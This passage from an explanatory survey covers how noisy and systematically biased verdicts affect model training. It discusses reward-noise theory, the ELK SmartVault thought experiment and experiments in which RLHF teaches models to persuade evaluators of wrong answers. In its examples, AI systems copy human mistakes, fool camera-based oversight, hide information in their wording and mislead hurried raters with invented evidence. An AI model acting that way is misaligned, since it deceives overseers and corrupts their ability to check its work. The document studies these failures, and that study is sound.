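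The correction also amplifies chance variation. When the two error rates add up to 90%, it divides by 0.1, which can multiply the loss by as much as ten, so training needs many more verdicts to average out the variation. If the two rates are equal, correcting a simple count of errors doesn't change which model does best, because the uncorrected count already ranks the models correctly.

### Memorising the mistakes

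Angluin and Laird's learner chooses from a fixed list of rules, but a large neural network is so flexible that it can also memorize the wrong labels one by one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave the images in a standard training set random labels. Large networks still learned to reproduce those labels perfectly, although the labels contained nothing that could help with new images.

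The disagreement formula doesn't apply to a model that has memorised its training verdicts, because the model's errors match the rater's. A developer can detect memorisation without gold labels by keeping some verdicts out of training. The model can't have memorised these held-out verdicts, so the formula works for them if their errors are random. If disagreement keeps falling on the training verdicts but starts rising on the held-out ones, the model is probably memorising the rater's errors.

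In practice, networks can learn a lot before this happens. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. They changed some labels at random once, before training, so repeated passes could not average the errors away. The network misclassified 1.01% of new digits when trained with correct labels, 2.29% with half the labels wrong, and 8.23% with 80% wrong.

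A network can learn to classify digits even when most of its labels are wrong, because the errors are split among nine other digits. If 80% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, an image of a 7 has a 20% chance of the label "7" and about a 9% chance of each other label. The correct label is still the most common one, and it remains so until 90% of the labels are wrong, compared with 50% when there are only two possible answers.

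Guan and colleagues also suggest measuring a noisy label's value by how much information it gives about the true one. By this measure, it takes about 4.5 labels with a 50% chance of being wrong to match one correct label, and about 52 labels with an 80% chance. The 50,000 labels with an 80% error rate were therefore worth roughly 1,000 correct ones. The experiment demonstrates the theory cleanly, but a program made the errors. People are more likely to confuse a 4 with a 9 than with a 0, and more likely to make mistakes on the same badly written digits.

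Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, and several training methods use this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Co-teaching, which trains two networks at once. Each network selects the examples it fits most easily, since these are the most likely to have correct labels, and the other network trains on them.

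### Random errors in rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers and random errors affect the rewards they get. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. A right answer earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 when judgement is perfect. It is 0.6 when both error rates are 20%, and also when one is 30% and the other is 10%. When both rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, as before.

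Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and divides by the spread of their rewards. If p is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, then

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, as long as the policy sometimes gives right answers and sometimes wrong ones, so the sign of J decides the direction:

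- If J is above zero, wrong answers die out.
- If J is zero, training has no direction.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Random errors that leave J positive would therefore slow learning without changing where it ends. The exception is a question that the policy never answers correctly. Then p is 1 and the rate of change is zero, even with perfect rewards, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

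The slowdown can be severe near the end of training. In this model, with perfect rewards, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time. With any fixed rate of false negatives, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Reaching 1% wrong answers then takes about ten times as long as reaching 10%, instead of about three times as long.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, with automatic tests of Python programs and deliberately corrupting the test results. As predicted, the model's score on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But the training run was short, and noise did lower the final score. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were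 false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. J alone therefore doesn't determine the final score, and false positives did more harm than false negatives in this experiment.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

Other researchers have run similar experiments, mostly in mathematics and programming. They used a program, called a *verifier*, to check the answers and then flipped some of the rewards at random. Because no person judged the answers, these experiments test only the theory of random error. How closely human errors resemble random flips is still an open question.

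In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems, with a reward of 1 when its final answer matched the answer key. They picked questions at random and flipped the rewards for all the model's answers to them, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Before training, the model scored about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score peaked at 75.85% without flips and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, training failed.

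However, the model may have learned little mathematics from these rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases that often appear in careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". The model still peaked at 70.21%, but its score later declined because it kept reasoning until it ran out of space. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the ability it needed, and that training mainly encouraged it to reason in a useful way. The failure at 50% still shows that the direction of the signal mattered when rewards depended on the answers. The reported scores are also peaks, which make an unsteady run look better than its final result would.

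Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, did much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed in the same study with only 30% of questions flipped, even though J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, since it also did poorly without flips. A low starting score can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen started at 5%.

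*Mirage or Method?* (2025) suggests that whether a model benefits from faulty rewards depends on how well it already suits the task. In its experiments, Llama-3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully in mathematics with faulty rewards, but it did improve on some tasks that suited it, even with random rewards.

Some of Qwen's success may also come from having seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH-500 score rises even when it is trained with meaningless rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, this model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Lv and colleagues used a different Qwen model, so these findings don't refute their result,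 but they are a reason not to rely on MATH-500 alone.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, avoided mathematics partly for this reason. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, checked each program with three tests, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. When they flipped all the results for a question together, the average late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without flips, for flip rates up to 20%. It was 2.0 points below that baseline at 30% and dropped substantially from 40% onwards. These estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval at a flip rate of 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

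Plesner and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how the flips were grouped. At a flip rate of 10%, flipping the rewards for all answers to a question together left the final score at 88.3%, compared with 88.4% in the clean run. Flipping the rewards of individual answers lowered it to 86.3%, and flipping individual test results lowered it to 85.2%. The last two figures each come from only two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and had flipped whole questions because they thought flipping single answers would have little effect.

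The way GRPO compares answers probably explains the difference. Suppose all eight of a model's answers to a question are right. They earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them, even if all eight rewards flip. But if only one reward flips, that answer scores far below the average, and GRPO pushes the model away from a right answer. When the answers differ in quality, flipping the whole group's rewards exactly reverses the push. With a flip rate of e, the average push is then 1 − 2e times the correct one, so it still points the right way if e is below 0.5.

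Random errors do more harm in some training setups. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports experiments in which random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. These runs used a fixed amount of training and a penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point. Errors weaken the training signal towards right answers but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy, and more training may not close that gap. The runs also left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

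A wrong answer key does different damage from a flipped reward. If the model never produces the wrong answer in the key, all its answers to that question fail and it learns nothing from them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested this by replacing some of the answers to 800 maths problems with text that the model was unlikely to write. Training raised the model's average score on six maths tests from 24.8% to 44.5% with a tenth of the answers replaced, to 38.7% with three tenths and to 36.1% with half. Yang and colleagues consider wrong answers that the model can produce itself more harmful, because training then rewards the mistake.

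Yang and colleagues also trained a model with half the labels wrong. At first, its accuracy rose about equally on the correctly and incorrectly labelled questions, as what it learned from the correct labels carried over to the mislabelled questions. Later, its accuracy on the mislabelled questions fell behind. A similar pattern occurs in neural networks trained on noisy labels.

### Correcting the rewards

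The corrected loss has a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues replace each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

If annotators accept 30% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.17 for an accepted answer and −0.5 for a rejected one. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, as they would with perfect rewards. In GRPO, the correction has to come after the step that subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread. Otherwise that step would cancel it, because the correction only shifts and scales the rewards.

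Cai and colleagues also propose a method that needs only the false-negative rate (FN). It gives an accepted answer a weight of FN and a rejected answer a weight of FN − 1. In the same example, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9, so a right answer averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6. On average, the method pushes the policy away from wrong answers and neither toward nor away from right ones. It estimates the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model re-check a random sample of the rejected answers.

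In one test, the verifier rejected correct answers because of their format. Gupta and Joshi report that the second method scored 31.2 in this test, compared with 20.4 without correction. With the errors that verifiers make naturally, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* reports a larger gain on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The rewards came from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted an estimated 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Correcting for these error rates raised the score of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model from 52.52% to 59.21%. The researchers estimated the rates from answers with known labels, so the correction still needed some ground truth. It also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, which is false when the policy can learn to write wrong answers that the judge tends to accept.

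### Rewards learned from human ratings

Lv and colleagues also tested reward models trained on human judgements. Using a dataset in which people had rated pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, they trained three reward models that picked the more helpful answer 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with each one and had GPT-4o compare the resulting models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with the 85% reward model won four percentage points more often than the one trained with the 75% reward model, and 25 points more often than the one trained with the 65% reward model. Human evaluators broadly agreed with GPT-4o.

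If these reward models made random errors, equally often in both directions, their J values would be 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and training with any of them should eventually give the same result. Training lasted only 200 steps, so slow learning may explain part of the gap. The weakest reward model also gave most answers similar scores, leaving smaller differences to learn from. But a reward model scores an answer based on its wording, so its errors probably weren't random. The ratings were for helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate.

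## Systematic human error

Unlike random errors, mistakes that raters share do not average out as verdicts accumulate. In the example of the 1,000 claims, nine raters in ten are wrong about each of the 100 claims that involve a misconception, and a model can learn these wrong answers just as it learns facts.

### Training favours the usual human answer

A model that always gives the true answer is right about all 1,000 claims. One that gives the answer most raters would give is right about the 900 ordinary claims and wrong about the other 100.

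| Model | Expected agreement on 900 ordinary claims | Expected agreement on 100 misconceptions | Agreement with one rater | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 720 | 10 | 73% | 100% |
| Gives the usual human answer | 720 | 90 | 81% | 90% |

Training therefore favours the less truthful model. A developer could easily miss this, because the favoured model is right on 90% of claims, while a single rater is right on only 73%. The model is more accurate than a single rater because it doesn't reproduce the raters' random errors, but it still makes the errors they share.

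When the verdicts have an error rate of e, a model disagrees with them at a rate of e + (1 − 2e)r, where r is the share of its answers that are wrong. For the misconceptions e is 0.9, so the rate is 0.9 − 0.8r. Each wrong answer on a misconception therefore reduces the expected number of disagreements by 0.8, while each wrong answer on an ordinary claim increases it by 0.6. A model that got all 100 misconceptions and 133 ordinary claims wrong would be right on only 77% of claims, yet it would agree with the verdicts slightly more often than a perfectly truthful model.

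### Two worlds with the same verdicts

A cleverer training program could not solve this using the same verdicts. Imagine two worlds with the same 1,000 claims, the same raters and the same ordinary facts. In world A, the popular answers to the 100 special claims are true, and raters get each of them right nine times in ten. In world B, the popular answers are false, and raters get them wrong nine times in ten. Every possible set of verdicts is equally likely in both worlds. By the usual rule for updating on evidence,

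odds of A to B after the verdicts = odds before × P(verdicts | A) / P(verdicts | B)

The last fraction is always 1. A learner that starts with even odds still has even odds after a million verdicts.

The training data look the same in both worlds, so the program has no basis for producing a different model in each. Each answer the model gives on the 100 claims is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its mistakes on these claims total 100 across the two worlds. A model that always gives the raters' answer makes no mistakes in A and 100 in B, and one that always gives the opposite answer does the reverse.

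Any remedy therefore needs a further assumption. The results on random error depend on raters being right more than half the time on every claim, which rules out world B. A developer can instead assume that certain experts are reliable, or that an instrument works. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes describing the actual evaluator to the model during training and an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. This could help a model drop biases, but only those that someone has already identified.

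Checking for logical consistency is also of limited help. People may believe both that they use a tenth of their brains and that damage to almost any part of the brain does harm. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, which suggests that at least one is false, but identifying which one requires other evidence.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considered a model that has information its judges lack. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

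The search may find a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal while a robber takes the real diamond. The video looks fine, so people approve the plan. But the predictor probably had to model the swap to predict the video correctly.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it by watching videos and supplying the answers. The researchers hope the reporter will become a *direct translator*, which converts the information in that state into human terms. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator would find the points that contain the diamond and report which description fits.

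They might instead get a *human simulator*, which uses the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

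People can correctly label the visible theft and the untouched diamond, and the two reporters give identical answers on those cases. Both reporters therefore fit error-free training data equally well, and the data cannot determine which one training will produce. If people also label the swap, they will wrongly answer "yes", and the human simulator will fit the data better. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake favours the human simulator because it copies the mistake. The model that agrees with 81% of verdicts has the same advantage.

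The untouched diamond and the perfect fake again receive the same human verdicts. This time, however, the predictor's internal state differs between the two cases, so the system contains the missing information. Training on the human answers does not reward the reporter for using it.

The argument rests on four premises:

- The predictor has worked out what really happens, as well as what the camera will show.
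- Human answers are the only training signal for the reporter.
- Once in use, the system will meet cases that would fool people.
- Training can find a human simulator at least as easily as a direct translator.

If the predictor doesn't detect the swap, no reporter can reveal it. If developers have true answers for some cases that would fool people, they can use those answers to favour the translator. The fourth premise is the hardest to assess, and most proposed remedies try to make it false.

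Christiano and colleagues test each training method they propose against the worst case, by trying to describe a plausible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. If they find one, they reject the method. A rejection therefore shows that the method is not guaranteed to work, which is a weaker claim than that it will usually fail.

The name "human simulator" can also mislead. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay on this problem, argues that the reporter may do its own reasoning from the video, much as a person would, without consulting the predictor or trying to please anyone. Such a reporter can answer questions that people can answer, but it has never learned to answer harder ones.

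### Using only confident answers

Christiano and colleagues begin with the obvious remedy of training the reporter only on questions that people can answer confidently. A weak AI system could operate the vault, so that people understand everything it does and notice any tampering. A reporter trained on these easy cases might then also answer honestly in difficult ones. But removing human mistakes only removes the human simulator's advantage, so the simulator and the honest reporter still fit the training data equally well.

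Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy when people share a misconception. Suppose ten raters judge each of the 1,000 claims, and the developer keeps only the claims on which at least nine agree. About 338 ordinary claims and 74 misconceptions would pass. The share of misconceptions would rise from 10% to 18%, because these raters agree more about the misconceptions. The filter would help if they agreed less about the misconceptions, but the developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which is the case.

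A developer could instead use labels from someone who knows more than the observer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault and tries to fool people watching the video. Suppose people could think of 100 software flaws, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, but the operator can label the case correctly. A reporter that copies the observer now makes mistakes in training, while a direct translator does not.

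A bad reporter could still reason like an unusually thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. It would match the operator's labels but miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, which Christiano and colleagues expect would widen the range of cases people can label. They see no guarantee that this would close the gap, because training a network to predict videos may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than doing science that people can follow.

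### Favouring simpler models

A direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's state. This seems simpler than a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. Penalising complexity during training might therefore favour the translator.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the comparison depends on the predictor's size. The human simulator doesn't become more complex as the predictor grows, because the human reasoning it simulates stays the same. The translator may become more complex, because if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, working out how many people are in the room from its state may require a long chain of definitions. Beyond some predictor size, the human simulator could be simpler than the translator.

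A complexity penalty also has to outweigh the better fit that a model gets by reproducing human mistakes. In the example of the claims, the usual human answer disagrees with 80 fewer verdicts per 1,000 than the true answer does. With 100,000 similar verdicts, the difference would grow to 8,000, while a fixed penalty would stay the same. A penalty large enough to outweigh this difference could also stop the model from learning complicated truths.

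Penalising computation looks somewhat more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a translator could look up the result, while a human simulator must reason from the video again. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that, on some training set, this penalty would favour the translator. But they also describe a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may not end up stealing it. A reporter penalised for computation could therefore save effort by reporting what people will believe.

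### Proposals from the ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the SmartVault argument, offered prizes for better methods. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won between $5,000 and $20,000. The winning proposals avoided the counterexamples published by then, but the organisers found new ones.

One proposal would reward a reporter for answers that change when the predictor's state changes. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, so it should score badly. But it could use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among stories consistent with the video, and its answers would then vary without becoming more accurate.

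Others suggested training a second AI system to use the reporter's answers, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's state, and rewarding the reporter when its answers are useful. A bad reporter could encode the information the second system needs in its choice of words. If the developer restricts the wording, the reporter could encode that information in answers that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

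A third approach could penalise sudden jumps in the answers during training. Suppose a robber repeatedly raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. Each attempt takes half as long as the previous one, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and the camera does not record it going up. A direct translator would treat the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, while a human simulator would switch from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". However, the predictor might store its conclusions as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump too.

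Another option is to compress the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but too little to reveal what people will see. The compressor could defeat this by working out what people would believe and storing only that. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether there would ever be enough computing power for this, and thought that real compressors would probably do some honest translation. These counterexamples are all thought experiments, so they show how a method might fail but give little idea of how often it would.

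### Whether interpretation is the real problem

Some critics argue that the problem is interpretation and that the search for truth is a distraction. A translator needs a dictionary that connects words to parts of the predictor's state, but it can build one only from the human answers, and many dictionaries may fit them. If "diamond" means "something that looks like a diamond on camera", the human answer is true in every row of the SmartVault table, including the swap. A translator that follows this dictionary faithfully could still mislead people.

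On this view, developers should study the predictor's internal workings to learn what it has concluded, even if the conclusion is wrong. Christiano and colleagues also treat finding the right correspondence, which they call *ontology identification*, as a central part of the problem. The objection identifies a real gap, since a reporter can be honest in its own terms and still give answers that are useless in human terms. But people who study a model's internals can also make systematic errors, and a reporter trained on their interpretations could copy those errors.

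### Whether models naturally learn the truth

A more optimistic objection is that models naturally learn to give true answers. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues for a limited version of this. If the training answers contain no mistakes, "work out the answer" may be a simpler rule than "work out what people think the answer is", which adds a step. But the more human biases the answers contain, the more likely the model is to learn to predict people's answers.

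*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether language models give more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones when both are equally common in the training text. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A program wrote the solutions without human judgement. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones the program could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

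When the errors were random, only the largest of the four models in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, favored correct solutions, scoring 59.0%. When the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, the largest model no longer favored correct solutions. It scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the solutions were equally long.

However, a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem, left 55.6% of the probability on the correct solution, so consistency alone doesn't determine whether a model will accept an error. The experiment also made the correct solution easier to learn than it would be with a common misconception, because correct solutions appeared as often as wrong ones instead of being outnumbered.

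### Evidence that models copy mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used labels from a weak model in place of human verdicts. In one experiment, the researchers trained simple students that could reproduce the weak model's mistakes exactly. On new examples, the students agreed with the weak model substantially more often than the weak model was right. This is a sign of copying, because a student that always answered correctly would agree with the weak model only when the weak model was right. Any further agreement must come from answers that both get wrong.

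The researchers also replaced the weak model's mistakes with the same number of random ones. They concluded that with enough of this data a student could become much more accurate than its labels, so the kind of error mattered as well as the number. In a simulation in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student at first became more accurate than its weak teacher, but with prolonged training its error rate slowly returned towards the teacher's. Stopping early can therefore help, but choosing when to stop requires some way to measure true accuracy. A steady training curve isn't enough, since *Stable but Wrong* (2026) found that training on persistently biased signals can settle on a wrong answer.

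*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) measured how often a model's mistakes coincide with mistakes in its training labels. A language model marked the names in a set of texts, and the researchers trained a second model on its labels. When the second model missed a name or marked only part of it, the first model had also made a mistake at that place in about 80% of cases. When the second model gave a name the wrong category, the figure was 55%. Some of this overlap may come from passages that are difficult for any model, so the percentages probably overstate direct copying.

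Models don't pick up every systematic mistake. Liu et al. (2026) trained models on the errors of students with misconceptions about how to solve problems. The models did not acquire the misconceptions from final answers alone, however much data they received. They also needed the intermediate steps, which show where the error occurs. A model can learn a mistaken belief about a single fact without such steps, because the belief is already contained in the judgement.

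### Wrong labels that match the model's own errors

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems whose answer keys contained the model's own wrong answers. A program rewarded the model when its answer matched the key.

Zhu and Kang first had to check that the wrong answers were really wrong. Eight of the 20 they sampled from an earlier study's dataset were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker did not recognise a different way of writing the same answer. Using GPT-5 models and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems. The earlier study had reported surprisingly good results from training on "incorrect" answers, and some of that success may have come from the correct ones among them.

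With a tenth of the labels wrong, accuracy averaged over five maths benchmarks was 1.5 percentage points lower than with clean labels. With all the labels wrong, it was 9.8 points lower, and the model did no better than one rewarded simply for putting its answer in a box. Any gains from training on wrong labels therefore probably had little to do with mathematics. Given several attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

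The model's average reward was also 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the right ones. It already tended to give those wrong answers, so training reinforced them and made it less likely to try alternatives. Using random whole numbers as labels did even more harm, reducing accuracy to below its level before training. This is consistent with the theory of random error, which requires the verdicts to carry some information about the truth.

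*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reached a milder conclusion with similar labels, replacing some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. It found that training was fairly robust overall, but that models differed greatly. Llama learned the wrong labels almost as fast as the right ones, so a high reward during training is little evidence that a model is learning to reason correctly.

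Corrections designed for random errors may not help with systematic ones. Zhu and Kang tested the method by Cai and colleagues that uses the false-negative rate, and supplied it with the true error rates. With half the labels wrong, this method and four other improved algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. Cai and colleagues' method adjusts all accepted answers equally, so it cannot identify which questions have a wrong label.

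Zhu and Kang also studied human annotators' mistakes in BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions paired with database queries that people wrote to answer them. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five large models on the original examples and, separately, on the corrected ones, and tested them on a different set that other people had corrected. The models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples, and the correction for random errors again brought no consistent improvement. The errors included misreadings of ambiguous questions, which different annotators could easily share, but Zhu and Kang did not measure how much of the loss came from these rather than from isolated slips.

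## Answers trained to win approval

When a model writes the answers that people judge, training changes which mistakes those people make. This does not happen when people label a fixed set of claims, because they make their mistakes before training begins. If a teacher's pupils learn which wrong answers she marks as correct, they will hand in more of them, and her false-positive rate will rise even though she marks exactly as she did before.

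Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of persuasive wrong answers. At first, half of a model's answers are right, 45% are wrong in the ordinary way and 5% are wrong but persuasive. In each round of training, the developer keeps only the approved answers and trains the model to produce the three kinds in the same proportions. After n rounds, their shares are in the ratio

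0.5 × 0.9ⁿ : 0.45 × 0.1ⁿ : 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ

| Rounds | Right | Ordinary wrong | Persuasive wrong | Approval rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 54% | 19% |
| 1 | 83% | 8% | 9% | 84% | 54% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.1% | 11% | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 91% | 95% |
| 60 | 28% | 0% | 72% | 94% | 95% |

Training improves accuracy a great deal at first because it removes the ordinary wrong answers. Accuracy peaks after three rounds and then falls, while approval keeps rising. J, which is one minus the sum of the judge's two error rates, starts at about 0.7 and drops below zero by the third round, as accuracy starts to fall. A developer who tested the judge before training would have thought it reliable.

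The decline happens because the judge approves persuasive wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. If the judge approved only 85% of the persuasive wrong answers, right answers would slowly replace them.

### Correctness, ratings and scores

In RLHF, a policy can exploit the errors of the human raters or of the reward model. Researchers can tell which errors it exploited by comparing how three measures from Wen and colleagues change during training: correctness (R*), the human rating (R^human) and the training score (R^train).

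If all three rise, the model has improved. If only R^train rises, the model is exploiting a flaw in the automatic score that human judgements don't have. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer that earned high automatic scores for barely readable text. Developers can catch this by reading some of the output.

If R^train and R^human rise but R* doesn't, the model has become better at convincing people without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues call this *U-Sophistry* (the U is for "unintended"). It is harder to achieve than fooling a reward model, because R^human isn't used in training, and harder to catch, because developers who read the output can be fooled too.

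### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF produces this result, using the reading questions and programming problems described earlier. They cut each reading question to two choices, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had the model pick one and argue for it. They used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, and trained both on example answers before RLHF.

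The reading task was tried with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments from an earlier study, which had set no time limit. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Passing those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between the evaluators and the full set of tests.

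Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge answers for the reading task and 20 to judge programs, then dropped those who did badly or cheated in a trial phase. This left 35 native English speakers from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, for the reading task and ten students with Python experience for the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per reading answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from models before and after RLHF. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

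| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluator error, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed.

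The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result either. Evaluators also put in no less effort after RLHF. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after, and on the programming task, they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

The evaluators' comments suggest that arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before RLHF, but were more consistent afterwards, with evidence that looked relevant even when the model had invented it or quoted it selectively. The comments also suggest that wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests, which these programs often passed.

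When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness in a control experiment, correctness improved and the false-positive rate rose much less. This points to the flawed rewards as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with flawed rewards.

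Both models were small and are now several generations old. The evaluators had limited time, so the results may not apply to careful experts. The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback because the reward came from two easy tests.

### Missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more basic problem when they tried to build on this experiment. The experiment's code cut the reading passages so short that the policy rarely received the part it needed. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the choices and the policy's argument, but none of the passage.

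If a policy can't find the answer and the reward model scoring it can't check the answer, the policy can learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the policy chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. The difficulty was milder in programming, where the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. That code also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

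Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward setting with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, in the original. This reverses the original finding for that setting, but it doesn't show that the shortened passages caused the original result. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning may explain part of the difference.

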